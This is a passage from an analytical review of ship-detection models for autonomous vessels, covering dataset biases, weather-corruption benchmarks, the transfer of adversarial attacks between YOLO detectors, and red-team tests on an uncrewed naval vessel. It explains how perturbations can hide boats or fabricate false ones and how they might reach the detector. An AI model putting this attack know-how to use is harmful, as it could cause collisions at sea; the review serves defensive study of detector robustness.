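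Detection is considerably less accurate for small ships than for large ones. *WUTDet* (Liang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) describes 100,576 images filmed from a 35-metre supply vessel and other ships under way near Zhoushan, China. With a 640-pixel input, a small YOLOv8 model scored 87.2% on large ships, 69.1% on medium ones and 33.5% on small ones, defined as those covering less than 32 × 32 pixels in the original image. Part of this gap comes from the metric, mAP50-95, which heavily penalises small errors in position. Newer versions scored about the same on small ships (33.9% for YOLO11, 33.4% for YOLOv12 and 32.5% for YOLOv13), while the older YOLOX reached 50.0%.

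Liang and colleagues tested higher resolution on two non-YOLO detectors. Raising the input from 640 × 640 to 1,333 × 800 pixels increased one detector's score on small ships from 3.7% to 34.5%, but slowed it from 7.9 to 3.0 images per second. The other detector's score rose from 21.4% to 39.9%, and its speed fell from 11.8 to 6.1 images per second. YOLO would probably improve too, but the gain may differ because YOLOv8 already scores 33.5% at the lower resolution.

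### What the maritime image sets contain

A detector's score also depends on which boats are in the test images, and the main public datasets differ greatly in the boat sizes they cover. In the table, "small" means an area below 32 × 32 pixels and "large" means an area above 96 × 96 pixels.

| Image set | Images | Camera position | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeaShips, public part | 7,000 | Shore | 0.2% | 8.5% | 91.3% |
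| Singapore Maritime Dataset (SMD) | 20,367 | Mostly shore | 10.1% | 48.9% | 41.0% |
| ABOships-PLUS | 9,880 | Moving vessel | 30% | 48% | 22% |
| WUTDet | 100,576 | Moving vessels | 34.8% | 42.9% | 22.3% |

SeaShips labels six classes of ship, from ore carriers to fishing boats, but no buoys, sailing boats or people. Only 15 of its 9,221 labelled objects are small. A high score on SeaShips is therefore evidence that a detector can find large ships seen from shore, but it is almost no help in predicting whether the detector would find the boat in the calculation above.

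SMD consists of video from Singapore waters. *Object Detection and Classification Based on YOLO-V5 with Improved Maritime Dataset* (2022) explains that its labels were unreliable because non-expert volunteers had drawn some boxes too loosely and others too tightly, and had given similar-looking boats different labels. The paper introduces a corrected version, SMD-Plus, with tighter boxes, extra kayak labels and seven classes instead of ten. One deleted class, "swimming person", had no examples. A detector trained only on SMD or SMD-Plus has therefore had no labelled swimmers to learn from, even though swimmers are among the objects radar and AIS are most likely to miss.

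The ABOships-PLUS images were taken from a waterbus in the Finnish archipelago, so their viewpoint is closer to that of an autonomous ship. The dataset groups 33,227 objects into ships, powerboats, sailboats and stationary objects. The images show daylight and summer weather, including some rain, but no winter conditions. *A Benchmark for Maritime Object Detection with Centernet on an Improved Dataset* (2023), which introduced the dataset, tested the CenterNet detector on it and reported a best accuracy of 50.4% on small objects, 65.2% on medium ones and 82.5% on large ones.

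Those figures leave out the smallest boats. The researchers deleted 8,740 labels, about a fifth of the original set, because the objects covered less than 16 × 16 pixels. With the camera described above, a boat 10 metres long and 2 metres high would cover that many pixels only within about 420 metres. The unlabelled boats are still visible in the images but now count as background. Training can teach a detector to ignore them, and a test would count a correct detection of one as a false alarm.

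The same experiments show why developers start from public models, which attackers can also download. CenterNet reached an mAP50 of 74.4% when training started from COCO weights, compared with 68.4% for the best model trained from scratch.

WUTDet has far more small ships, but only one class, "ship". Liang and colleagues argue that the type of ship is not a primary concern in collision avoidance, although the collision rules treat a sailing boat differently from a motorboat. They also removed images that contained no ships or were badly blurred, so the dataset cannot be used to test how often a detector reports a ship on an empty sea, or how well it performs when spray badly blurs the image.

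Manasut and colleagues used three public maritime datasets to train the detectors they attacked, so similar limits affect the evidence on attacks.

### A benchmark of 25 image corruptions

The most detailed test of bad conditions comes from Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing the dependability of autonomous surface vehicles through robustness benchmarking*. They trained 13 models from four families of fast detectors (YOLOv8, SSD, NanoDet-Plus and the transformer-based RT-DETR) on clean images. They then used software to degrade the test images and measured how much accuracy remained.

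Fifteen of the 25 corruptions come from ImageNet-C, a standard test for image classifiers, and include fog, snow, sensor noise, blur and low contrast. Wang and colleagues added rain, water drops on the lens, sun glare and occlusion, where a square hides part of the object or its surroundings. They also added five fixed pairs, such as rain with fog, and one random pair. Each corruption has five levels of severity. The main measure is the share of clean accuracy that survives, averaged over the five levels:

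retained accuracy = [mAP50(level 1) + … + mAP50(level 5)] / [5 × mAP50(clean)] × 100%

The researchers tested all four model families on SeaShips. They also tested the YOLOv8 models on SMD, with every object in a single class, and on SSAVE, a set of 827 images from Belgian inland waterways. They trained and tested each model five times and averaged the results. The table gives the retained accuracy for some of the corruptions. YOLOv8n is the smallest YOLOv8 model and YOLOv8x is the largest. RT-DETR-R50 is the largest RT-DETR model tested.

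| Corruption | YOLOv8n, SeaShips | YOLOv8x, SeaShips | RT-DETR-R50, SeaShips | YOLOv8n, SMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water drops on lens | 98.3% | 99.3% | 99.3% | 84.4% |
| Sun glare | 95.5% | 96.7% | 95.7% | 93.5% |
| Fog | 95.0% | 98.2% | 99.4% | 90.2% |
| Rain | 78.2% | 90.0% | 75.5% | 63.4% |
| Gaussian noise | 76.1% | 83.7% | 87.1% | 56.5% |
| Snow | 59.3% | 74.9% | 58.4% | 44.9% |
| Low contrast | 57.0% | 69.6% | 93.8% | 52.6% |
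| Frost and fog | 41.7% | 60.4% | 56.3% | 44.9% |
| Low contrast and drops | 40.5% | 52.4% | 67.9% | 24.0% |
| Average of all 25 | 79.1% | 85.4% | 84.6% | 71.3% |

YOLOv8x and RT-DETR-R50 retained the most accuracy on average, and the difference between them is within the variation from run to run. RT-DETR-R50 lost little accuracy in low contrast but a quarter of it in rain, while YOLOv8x did better in rain and worse in low contrast. The SSD and NanoDet-Plus models retained only 72% to 76% of their accuracy on average.

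Within each family, larger models were more robust on average. This difference did not appear on clean SeaShips images, where YOLOv8n and YOLOv8x both reached an mAP50 of 99.3%. The larger model takes more computation, which tiling would multiply. On an older data-centre graphics processor, YOLOv8n handled 153 images per second and YOLOv8x about 56. If each tile took as long as one of those images, splitting each frame into six tiles would reduce these rates to about 25 and 9 frames per second. Nine frames per second would still be enough for most encounters between ships, though a small on-board computer might process far fewer.

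Two corruptions together can do more damage than their separate effects suggest. On SeaShips, YOLOv8n retained 98.3% of its accuracy with drops and 57.0% with low contrast. Multiplying these gives an expected 56% for the pair, but the model retained only 40.5%. For rain with fog, the same calculation gives 74%, close to the measured 75%. A ship's operator therefore can't rely on testing each condition separately.

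The same group's earlier conference study, *Navigating the Waters of Object Detection* (2024), used only the 15 standard corruptions. It did not include rain, lens drops, sun glare, mixed conditions or the RT-DETR detector. It also found that larger models were generally more robust.

Wang and colleagues suggest several remedies, including training on corrupted images, cleaning up images before detection, and adding a monitor that warns when the detector is unreliable, but they tested none of these. They offer their corruption software for training as well as testing, but warn against using the same corrupted images for both.

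### How far to trust the glare and fog results

The mild effect of glare may be partly due to how the benchmark simulates it. The software draws a bright disc with four spikes at the top edge of an object's box. It doesn't draw the long band of glitter that a low sun leaves on the water. In a SeaShips image the disc is 100 to 180 pixels across, which would obscure part of a large ship but completely cover a boat 8 pixels wide. SMD frames contain almost eight objects on average, so glare centred on one may leave the others clear.

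The sample sizes differ as well. The corrupted version of SeaShips has 700 images for each corruption, while SMD's has 133 and SSAVE's only 83. Averaging over five severity levels can also hide failures, since a figure of 57% could combine nearly normal results under mild corruption with near-zero results under severe corruption.

WUTDet reports detection scores in real weather. The small YOLOv8 model's score fell from 61.7% in normal conditions to 56.7% in rain, but surprisingly rose to 63.9% in glare, 67.1% in fog and 69.9% in low light. Liang and colleagues write that fog degraded every model, but in their results every model scored higher in fog than in normal conditions.

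This does not mean that fog helps. The foggy and normal images show different scenes, with an average of 2.9 labelled ships per foggy image and 4.0 per normal one. People can label only the ships they can see, so a ship fully hidden by fog doesn't count as missed. The training images also included all of these conditions. The simulated tests avoid the labelling problem because Wang and colleagues kept the labels from the clean images, so a ship that disappears into artificial fog still counts as a miss.

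Neither test shows how much confidence the detector lost, because average precision depends only on how the scores rank. The 95% that YOLOv8n retained in fog therefore does not guarantee that its detections stayed well above a ship's confidence threshold.

### Average-case and worst-case robustness

A corruption test measures average-case robustness. Researchers choose a set of conditions C in advance and average the detector's performance over them. An attack tests the worst case, the most harmful change within a limit. In terms of the loss L, the two quantities are

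average case: mean of L(c(x), y) over the corruptions c in C

worst case: maximum of L(x + δ, y) over all δ with no pixel change larger than ε

Good average performance is weak evidence about the worst case, because the harmful changes can be extremely rare. In the earlier example of hiding a boat, random noise typically moved the logit about 1,109 times less than a computed perturbation of the same size. The computed perturbation's effect is therefore about 1,109 standard deviations from the random average, and no realistic number of random tests would find it. Fog and rain have more structure than noise, but their structure doesn't depend on the network's gradient either.

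A detector that resists small perturbations may still fail in bad weather, because weather can change pixel values by much more than the perturbation budget. Suppose a dark hull has a pixel value of 60 and the sea around it 120. If haze cuts the contrast to a tenth, the values become 87 and 93. Each has changed by 27, more than three times the maximum change of 8 under a budget of 8/255.

Weather can still make an attack easier by bringing the detector's confidence closer to the threshold. Suppose haze has lowered the boat's confidence from 0.75 to 0.40. Its logit is then about −0.4 and has to fall by only 0.7 to reach the threshold of 0.25, compared with 2.2 in clear weather. If the gradients stayed the same, a perturbation of about 2.5/255 would be enough instead of 8/255. This applies to a digital perturbation added after the camera has taken the picture, whereas fog, glare and spray would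 also obscure a printed patch. The gradients would probably change in haze too, so the calculation illustrates the risk but doesn't predict its size.

### Whether anyone has measured both

Outside the maritime field, *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) evaluated 61 object detectors and 76 segmentation models, which label every pixel of an image, under both attacks and corruptions. It scored each model by its worst result, whereas Wang and colleagues used averages. Segmentation models that resisted attacks better also tended to resist corruptions better, but the link was not strong and appeared only when the attack's limit applied to the total change in the image. With the usual limit of 8/255 per pixel, almost every segmentation model failed completely, including those that coped better with corruptions. The paper concludes that improving one kind of robustness might not improve the other.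 For detectors, it reports only a weak positive link between accuracy on clean images and resistance to attacks.

*Delving into YOLO Object Detection Models* (Apostolidis and Papakostas, 2025) tested versions from YOLOv3 to YOLO11 on 5,000 COCO images. It used FGSM and PGD attacks and six corruptions, including fog, noise and motion blur, and found the large YOLOX models the most robust. The attacks were probably too weak to show the worst case, so this result is only weak evidence that robustness to attacks and robustness to corruptions go together. The paper describes the attacks as black-box, and its PGD step was as large as the biggest budget tested. With the smaller budgets, each step overshot the limit and the algorithm had to clip it back, which left little room for the gradual adjustment that makes PGD stronger than FGSM.

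No published study appears to measure robustness to both corruption and attacks on the same maritime detector. Wang and colleagues tested only corruption, and Manasut and colleagues tested attacks. Both studies included the smallest and largest YOLOv8 models, but each group trained its own, so the results can't be paired. It is therefore unknown whether YOLOv8x, which is more robust in snow or low contrast, is also more resistant to a TOG attack.

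## Do attacks carry over from one detector to another?

Two published studies have used images of ships to test transfer attacks, in which an attacker computes a perturbation on a surrogate model and uses it against a different target model. In both studies, small perturbations did only modest damage when the surrogate and the target shared no maritime training images.

### Why a perturbation can work on another model

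In the earlier example of hiding a boat, a white-box attacker moved every input in the right direction and lowered the boat's logit by 2.2. An attacker who follows a surrogate's gradient will move some inputs the wrong way for the target. Suppose every input has the same influence, and the two models agree on the right direction for a share a of the inputs. The target's logit then falls by

(2a − 1) × 2.2

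| Inputs on which the models agree | Fall in the target's logit | Boat's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (chance) | 0 | 0.75 |
| 55% | 0.22 | 0.71 |
| 75% | 1.1 | 0.50 |
| 100% (white-box) | 2.2 | 0.25 |

Agreement on 55% of the inputs gives only a tenth of the white-box effect, but that is still about 110 times the shift typically caused by random noise of the same size. Some transfer is therefore possible even between models that are only slightly alike. Hiding a confidently detected boat at this budget requires almost complete agreement. If haze has already lowered the boat's confidence to 0.40, its logit needs to fall by only 0.7, which requires agreement on about 66% of the inputs.

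Different models fail on the same attacks more often than chance would predict because they learn from similar data. In training, a network learns to tell a hull from water partly by faint textures, called non-robust features, that a tiny change to the image can reverse. Two networks that have learned the same texture tend to fail when the same change disturbs it. Shared pretraining can also have this effect, since a network retrained on ships keeps much of what it learned from its first set of images.

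In *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026) measured how much each kind of similarity between detectors affects transfer. They trained 60 detectors of faked face images, combining six network designs, two kinds of pretraining and five sets of training images. They used each detector as a surrogate against the other 59, giving 3,540 transfers for each of two attacks with a budget of 8/255. The attacks were AutoAttack, which combines several standard methods, and CW-EOT, which looks for a perturbation that still works after small rotations, shifts, changes in scale and added noise.

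The table shows how many percentage points a shared trait added to the attack's success rate, with the other measured traits held fixed.

| Trait shared by surrogate and target | AutoAttack | CW-EOT |
|---|---|---|
| Same network design | 22.3 | 13.5 |
| Same pretraining | 9.4 | 21.3 |
| Same training images | 3.2 | 19.0 |
| Same broad family (convolutional or transformer), different design | 3.7 | 7.1 |

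All four traits helped both attacks, but their order of importance depended on the attack. Mamede and colleagues suggest that networks of the same design are sensitive to similar small changes, while networks trained on the same images learn overlapping cues. They didn't measure gradients or internal features, so this explanation is tentative. Their models were image classifiers that only labeled pictures "real" or "fake", so the percentages do not carry over to YOLO.

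The effect of pretraining is the most relevant to ships, because a maritime developer and an attacker can both start from the same public COCO weights.

### What weakens transfer

An iterative attack tailors the image more closely to the surrogate at every step. Some of these changes exploit quirks of the surrogate that the target doesn't share, so they don't help fool the target.

Nguyen and colleagues tested seven detectors, all trained on COCO, against EBAD, an attack designed to change objects' labels. They used a budget of 10/255 and tested every combination of surrogate and target on 500 images. White-box attacks lowered mAP by between 8.0% and 43.4% of its clean value. When the surrogate was a different model from the target, the average drop for each target was between 4.4% and 11.1%.

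Two of the seven were YOLOv3 detectors that differed in their backbone, the part of the network that extracts features from the image. The one with the smaller MobileNet backbone lost 43.4% in the white-box attack but only 7.6% when the other YOLOv3 was the surrogate. The other lost 22.8% in the white-box attack and 6.2% when the MobileNet version was the surrogate. Even between detectors with the same YOLO version and training images, the transferred attacks had only about a sixth to a quarter of the white-box effect.

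Attacks sometimes transferred better when the surrogate and the target shared a backbone. RetinaNet, a one-stage detector, lost 10.5% to 19.1% when the surrogate had the same backbone and 7.1% to 10.3% when it did not. For DETR, a transformer-based detector, a shared backbone made no consistent difference. Transfer could also be stronger in one direction than the other. DETR lost 8.2% to a perturbation computed on the MobileNet version of YOLOv3, while that YOLOv3 lost only 3.4% to one computed on DETR.

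White-box tests are a poor predictor of how well a detector resists transferred attacks. The MobileNet version of YOLOv3 was the most vulnerable of the seven detectors to a white-box attack but the least vulnerable, on average, to attacks generated on other models.

Resizing an image can also weaken transfer. Suppose an attacker computes a perturbation for a frame 1,920 pixels wide, and the ship's software shrinks the frame to 640 pixels by averaging 3 × 3 blocks. If the changes to neighbouring pixels were independent, they would partly cancel, and the typical change would shrink to a third. An attacker who knows the resizing method can account for it when computing the perturbation, but one who doesn't know whether the software resizes or tiles frames has to guess.

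### 42 detectors attacking one another

Manasut and colleagues ran the largest transfer test on maritime images. They trained two sizes each of YOLOv3, YOLOv5 and YOLOv8 on three datasets, ABOships-PLUS, SeaShips and SMD-Plus. They trained each of the six models separately on every dataset, every pair of datasets and all three together, so seven combinations produced 42 detectors. Every detector started from COCO weights and trained for 30 epochs (passes through the training images) at 640 × 640 pixels.

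Each detector then served as the surrogate for attacks on all 42, including itself. This gave 1,764 attacks, of which 42 were white-box and 1,722 were transfers. For each attack, the researchers perturbed the target's own validation images with the surrogate's gradients, using TOG fabrication with a budget of 8/255 and ten steps. They measured the share of the target's mAP50 that the attack removed, so a fall from 0.90 to 0.81 counts as 10%.

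mAP50 fell by an average of 8.6% when the surrogate was the small YOLOv3-tiny, and by 10.9% when it was YOLOv5 or YOLOv8. These averages include the white-box attacks, which made up 7 of the 294 attacks for each type of surrogate. Even if every white-box attack had reduced mAP50 to zero, together they would account for only 2.4 percentage points of the average.

The paper divides the attacks by whether the surrogate and target shared any training data, but it appears to have swapped the two counts, giving 1,332 attacks without shared data and 432 with it. The seven dataset combinations form 49 ordered pairs, of which only 12 have no dataset in common. Six of these pair one single dataset with another, and six pair a single dataset with the combination of the other two. Each pair has six surrogate models and six target models, so there should be 12 × 36 = 432 attacks without shared data and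 37 × 36 = 1,332 with it. A later analysis in the paper correctly gives 432 attacks without shared data.

The averages for YOLOv5 and YOLOv8 fit the corrected counts. YOLOv8 surrogates caused an average loss of 12.7% with shared data and 10.9% overall, so the attacks without shared data must have averaged about 5.5%. The same calculation for YOLOv5 gives 12.8% with shared data and 5.0% without. With the paper's own counts, the averages without shared data would be about 10%, which conflicts with the lower averages the paper reports elsewhere.

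YOLOv3-tiny is an exception because its attacks appear to have transferred better without shared data. They reportedly averaged 8.0% with shared data and 8.6% overall, so those without shared data would have to average 10.7%. One of the reported figures may be a misprint. If both figures are right, attacks from the smallest surrogate transferred best without shared data, although the paper found no significant difference between surrogate types in that group.

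### How much does shared training data matter?

In an earlier study, *An Empirical Study on Cross-Data Transferability of Adversarial Attacks on Object Detectors*, Staff, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained detectors on sets of images that overlapped to different degrees and attacked them with TOG. The attacks transferred better between models that had more training data in common.

Manasut and colleagues report results for surrogates trained on a single dataset. The last column of the table below can be calculated from the other two, because each of these surrogates was tested against three dataset combinations that exclude its own data and four that include it.

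| Surrogate's training data | Average mAP50 loss, all targets | Targets without that data | Targets with that data (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABOships-PLUS | 13.5% | 2.2% | 21.9% |
| SeaShips | 5.7% | 6.4% | 5.2% |
| SMD-Plus | 9.1% | 7.4% | 10.3% |

Attacks from surrogates trained on ABOships-PLUS seem ten times as strong when the target shares data with the surrogate, but much of that difference may come from the targets. The paper notes that detectors trained and tested on ABOships-PLUS lost the most under attack, which it attributes to the dataset's small boats and to ships that blend into the background. These difficult images are in the test set of every target that shares data with an ABOships-PLUS surrogate, and of no other target.

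SeaShips surrogates did slightly worse against targets that shared their data. Here, the difficult ABOships-PLUS images are instead more common among targets that don't share the data, appearing in two of the three combinations without SeaShips and two of the four with it.

Across the whole experiment, 62% of the attacks with shared data had a target trained on ABOships-PLUS, compared with 42% of those without. The group with shared data also includes all the white-box attacks. Even if these removed all of the target's mAP50, excluding them would lower the YOLOv8 surrogates' average with shared data only from 12.7% to 9.9%, still well above the 5.5% without shared data. The comparison supports an effect of shared data but probably exaggerates its size. A fairer test would attack the same target with two surrogates that differed only in whether they had seen the target's training images.

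Training the surrogate on more datasets strengthened attacks only when it increased the chance that the surrogate and target shared training data. Attacks from surrogates trained on all three datasets caused an average loss of 11.2%, compared with 9.4% for surrogates trained on one. When the surrogate and target shared no data, attacks from surrogates trained on two datasets did not differ significantly from those from surrogates trained on one.

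All 42 detectors started from COCO weights, so even the attacks "without shared data" do not test transfer between unrelated models. In one in six of these attacks, the surrogate and target were the same YOLO model and so started from the same weights. Shared pretraining mattered a lot in the study of fake-image detectors, so these attacks might do less harm to a target trained from scratch.

It is also unclear how much of the 2% to 7% loss comes from the attack, because Manasut and colleagues did not report how random noise of the same strength affects their detectors. Nguyen and colleagues measured this on COCO, where random noise of up to 10/255 lowered mAP50 by 1.9% to 5.9%, depending on the detector, and by 2.4% and 2.8% for the two YOLOv3 models. The images and perturbation budgets differ, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but random noise alone can cause a loss close to the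 few per cent seen in transfer.

The statistical tests also need caution because they treat the attacks as independent results, although the same 42 detectors appear in them repeatedly. The researchers trained each detector only once, and an unusually weak one would affect 42 attacks as a target and another 42 as a surrogate. Mamede and colleagues addressed this by recalculating their results with each detector left out in turn, which gives a more realistic margin of error.

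### One class and a score that can overlook false boxes

The three maritime datasets use different class lists, so Manasut and colleagues merged every label into a single class, "maritime object". This let them combine the datasets but ruled out testing for mislabelling, because an attack that made a detector mistake a sailing boat for a motorboat would not change the score.

Merging the classes also changes the attacker's task and the loss used in the attack. With only one class, YOLOv8's class score determines whether there is an object, much as objectness does in YOLOv5. The results may therefore differ for a detector that separates buoys, ferries and kayaks.

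The choice of mAP50 matters more, because the attack was meant to create false ships, and average precision falls only when false boxes rank above correct ones. Suppose a test set contains four vessels, and the detector finds them all with confidences of 0.90, 0.85, 0.80 and 0.70. An attack then adds 50 false vessels with confidences between 0.30 and 0.60. These all rank below the real vessels, so average precision stays at 1. But a ship with a confidence threshold of 0.25 would pass all 54 detections to its route planner.

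If another four false boxes had a confidence of 0.75, they would rank above the last real vessel. Precision at that vessel would drop to 4/8 and average precision to 0.875. The other 50 false boxes would not affect the score.

In experiments, fabrication lowers mAP less than other attacks do. In white-box tests on YOLOv3, Nguyen and colleagues found that TOG fabrication lowered mAP by 27.5%, compared with 39.2% for the vanishing attack and 60.2% for the untargeted one. For the two-stage Faster R-CNN, the losses were 14.8%, 30.8% and 55.6%, respectively.

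Manasut and colleagues give the first TOG paper's formula for fabrication. TOG's creators later relabelled that formula "untargeted", so the maritime losses may include missed ships as well as false ones. Counting false boxes and missed vessels at a fixed confidence threshold would separate the two errors and be more relevant to navigation than an average loss of 11%.

### An earlier test with image classifiers as surrogates

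Two years earlier, Lee and Lee (2023), in *Evaluating the Vulnerability of YOLOv5 to Adversarial Attacks*, used surrogates less similar to the target detector. They computed perturbations on six pretrained image classifiers, including AlexNet and ResNet50, and tested them on YOLOv5s, a small detector they had retrained on SMD-Plus. Combining the six classifiers with four attack methods and five perturbation budgets gave 120 perturbed versions of the test images.

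These results are the scores of a detector trained on SMD-Plus and run on perturbed images from the test set, so they are evidence about transfer. The paper presents the experiment as an attack on training data, in which a developer unknowingly trains on perturbed images, but the results do not show what happens when a detector learns from such images.

Lee and Lee give the budget on a scale from 0 to 1, so 0.01 is about 2.6/255 and 0.1 is about 25.5/255. The detector's accuracy on clean images was 0.896. The table shows the lowest and highest accuracy across the six surrogates.

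| Budget (0 to 1) | Budget (out of 255) | Accuracy under FGSM | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.6 | 0.83–0.87 | 0.81–0.84 |
| 0.05 | 12.8 | 0.57–0.81 | 0.71–0.78 |
| 0.1 | 25.5 | 0.36–0.61 | 0.61–0.73 |
| 0.2 | 51 | 0.04–0.42 | 0.60–0.73 |
| 0.3 | 76.5 | 0.01–0.13 | 0.59–0.71 |

PGD removed 6% to 10% of the clean accuracy at the smallest budget and 19% to 32% at a budget of 0.1. The paper doesn't define "accuracy" for a detector, which can mislabel objects, miss them, or detect ones that aren't there, so these losses are not comparable with losses in mAP50.

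At the larger budgets, the single-step FGSM did far more damage than PGD, the reverse of what happens in white-box attacks. One reason is that PGD, which starts from the clean image in the paper's algorithm, took 20 steps of 0.01 and so could change a pixel value by at most 0.2. Raising the budget from 0.2 to 0.3 therefore didn't let it change pixels any further, and accuracy hardly changed.

Iterative FGSM had the same limit and no random element, so under the published settings it should have produced identical images at 0.2 and 0.3, but the reported accuracies differ by 0.002 to 0.016. The software may not have followed those settings exactly, and differences of this size between the surrogates probably mean little.

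PGD could reach a budget of 0.1 in ten steps, so the step limit doesn't explain why FGSM did better against YOLOv5s at that budget. FGSM changes almost every pixel by the full budget, while PGD refines its changes to suit the surrogate and may leave many pixels short of the limit. This difference would favor FGSM if much of the damage to YOLOv5s came simply from the amount of distortion.

A random-noise control would have tested this explanation, but Lee and Lee didn't include one. At a budget of 0.3, FGSM shifts pixel values by about 76 out of 255, and even random noise that strong can make a detector fail. In the corruption benchmark by Wang and colleagues, Gaussian noise left the smallest YOLOv8 model with 56.5% of its clean accuracy on SMD. The near-zero scores at the bottom of the FGSM column are therefore not good evidence of transfer.

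The experiment also included momentum FGSM, but Lee and Lee set the momentum factor to 0.001, so each step kept almost nothing of the previous direction. Their results therefore provide little evidence about whether momentum helps attacks transfer to a maritime detector.

### What the two maritime studies support together

Attacks do transfer between maritime detectors, but only weakly when the perturbation is small and the attacker has none of the target's training data. The best evidence for transfer comes from Manasut and colleagues' attacks with shared data, where the average loss of about 10% to 13% is larger than noise of that strength usually causes. Without shared data, the losses of 2% to 7% are too close to the likely effect of noise to show whether the attacks transferred. Lee and Lee's results at the smallest perturbation budget are also modest, and their larger losses come with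 distortion that could cause much of the loss by itself.

An attacker may easily obtain the images used to train a detector. Only a few large public sets of ship images exist, and if a developer uses one of them, an attacker can train a surrogate on the same images. Collecting images privately makes a close surrogate harder to build, but the detector may still start from public COCO weights.

Average losses are also a poor measure of how attacks affect the boats that matter most. In the COCO tests by Nguyen and colleagues, an attack computed with four surrogates lowered the score of the MobileNet version of YOLOv3 by 15.1% on small objects and 8.3% on large ones. It lowered the score of a version of RTMDet, a newer one-stage detector, by 23.3% and 8.3%. Most distant boats would count as small. As with WUTDet, part of the gap comes from the stricter metric used for these size groups.

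### Several surrogates and newer detectors

The maritime studies used one surrogate for each perturbation. An attacker can instead compute a perturbation that works on several models at once, so that it depends less on the quirks of any one model. Nguyen and colleagues tested this approach on two detectors that were not among the surrogates. When they increased the number of surrogates from two to four, the loss of mAP50 rose from 7.0% to 9.5% for the MobileNet version of YOLOv3 and from 16.6% to 25.5% for DETR.

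Another option is to make a separate perturbation on each surrogate and keep whichever works. Mamede and colleagues found that a perturbation from a single surrogate fooled the target in 7.2% of cases on average with AutoAttack and 19.5% with CW-EOT. When they tried the perturbations from every other model and both attacks, at least one fooled the target in 96.4% of cases. The figure was still 64.5% when they excluded surrogates that shared the target's network design or its full set of training images.

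These higher figures are upper bounds, because the researchers could test each perturbation against the target and count an image as a success if any of them worked. An attacker would need similar feedback from the ship's detector, which a vessel under way normally doesn't provide. The figures still show that a low average across surrogates, such as the 11% in the maritime experiment, does not prove that a detector is robust. The result from the most damaging surrogate for each target would be a better measure of its risk.

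Newer detectors seem to resist transferred perturbations better. With four surrogates, the RTMDet models lost 9.8% to 12.3% of their mAP50, while most of the older detectors that were not surrogates lost 20% to 28%. All four surrogates were older designs, so the newer models may have benefited from being different. But the advantage remained when Nguyen and colleagues paired YOLOv3 with GLIP, a recent model trained on both images and text. The RTMDet models then lost only about 7% to 8%.

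For recent YOLO versions, the 2026 evidence comes mainly from visible patches. *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* (2026) tested patches on 21 COCO-pretrained models, from YOLOv9 through YOLOv12. Some of the patches came from surrogate models already trained to resist earlier patches. In some of the experiments, patches from more heavily hardened surrogates were less effective against ordinary detectors, possibly because the two kinds of model had developed different internal responses. *AdvSerial* (2026), which covers patches against pedestrian detectors, found that transfer was strongest within the YOLO family, but it tested no YOLO version later than YOLOv5.

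Results for patches cannot be used to predict how a faint perturbation of the whole image would transfer. No published study appears to have repeated the maritime experiment on YOLO11, YOLOv12 or YOLO26. YOLO26 would be especially useful to test because its two heads share one backbone. Attacking both with the same perturbations would show whether the heads' different output designs affect transfer when the features and training data stay the same.

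## How a perturbation reaches the detector: video feed, training images or a painted surface

In the transfer experiments, the altered pixels were already in the detector's input. On a ship, an attacker has to get them there. The attacker can change the camera's data on its way to the detector, the images used to train the detector before the ship sails, or something in the camera's view, such as the side of a boat. Nearly every attack described so far requires control of the camera's data, which few people on or off a ship have.

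### The vessels in the Plymouth tests

In *A Red Teaming Framework for Securing AI in Maritime Autonomous Systems*, Walter, Barrett and Tam (2023) tried all three routes on vessels run by the University of Plymouth. They mainly tested Bauza, an experimental Royal Navy vessel with no crew. An operator normally steers it from shore over a satellite link. If the link drops, software on board takes over and uses a YOLOv8 detector to watch the view ahead. The developers had retrained a public YOLOv8 model on marine images they collected themselves.

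When Bauza loses its link, it continues its mission if the camera shows no objects. If the camera shows any object, Bauza stops until the link returns. A false detection therefore delays the vessel, while a missed boat can cause a collision. Bauza had no defences against adversarial attacks, and no other type of sensor backed up the camera.

For tests that would have been dangerous with a vessel of Bauza's weight, the team ran the same detector on a much smaller craft, Yellow Tin, and kept its throttle under manual control. In an earlier paper, *Adversarial AI Testcases for Maritime Autonomous Systems* (Walter, Barrett and colleagues, 2023), the same group concluded that attacks have different effects at sea than in a laboratory.

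### Altering the video feed

Each pixel records the light from one small part of the scene. An attacker outside the ship who wanted to raise one pixel by 8 steps and lower its neighbour by 8 would have to recolour tiny areas of sea and sky and keep them lined up with the camera as the ship rolls. A full-image perturbation therefore has to be added after the light reaches the sensor, which requires control of the camera's software, the network that carries the video, or the computer that runs the detector. Later software that compresses or shrinks the image may remove part of the perturbation.

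Walter and colleagues tested this kind of attack digitally, on a picture of a boat. The detector's confidence in the boat fell from 0.82 to below the threshold of 0.3, so it missed the boat. In logits, that is a fall of at least 2.4, slightly more than the 2.2 in the earlier worked example. It is unclear whether the attacker needed the detector's weights or only its scores. According to the text, an evolutionary algorithm found the perturbation by trying random variations and keeping the most damaging ones, which requires only the scores. But the picture's caption gives a formula based on the gradient, which requires the weights.

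Perturbations of one pixel or 50 pixels had limited success at best, and the worked example suggests this is because so few pixels have little effect on the logit. Fifty pixels hold 150 input values, and at the average sensitivity assumed in that example, changing them all by their full range would shift the logit by only about 0.009. Pixels on the boat itself would have a larger effect.

Time is another obstacle, though a universal perturbation would avoid the delay. The TOG vanishing attack needed 0.37 seconds for one image, and Bauza's camera, which produces 60 frames per second, would deliver 22 frames in that time.

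Getting access to the video feed is a harder problem for the attacker. Walter and colleagues argue that anyone able to change the frames in real time could probably take control of the vessel's navigation computer by simpler means. Even an intruder who controlled only the video would have easier options than a perturbation, such as freezing the picture, replaying old footage of empty water, or erasing the boat from the image. None of these requires the detector's weights or a surrogate model, so the weak transfer between detectors would not prevent them.

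The advantage of a perturbation over these cruder methods is that the picture still looks normal to a person. However, an operator watching the video would still see the boat and could take over, whereas replayed footage would hide the boat from both the operator and the detector. The advantage is even smaller on Bauza, because the software is in charge only when the link is down and nobody ashore can see the video.

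Protecting the feed therefore mostly requires ordinary security. Walter and colleagues recommend controlling access to the vessel, particularly while it is stored or moved between sites.

### Altering the training images

An attacker can poison the training data without access to the ship, either by gaining access to the developer's stored images or by publishing images that the developer then uses. Bauza's developers downloaded some of their training images from the web and trained the detector on a cloud service, so both routes were conceivable.

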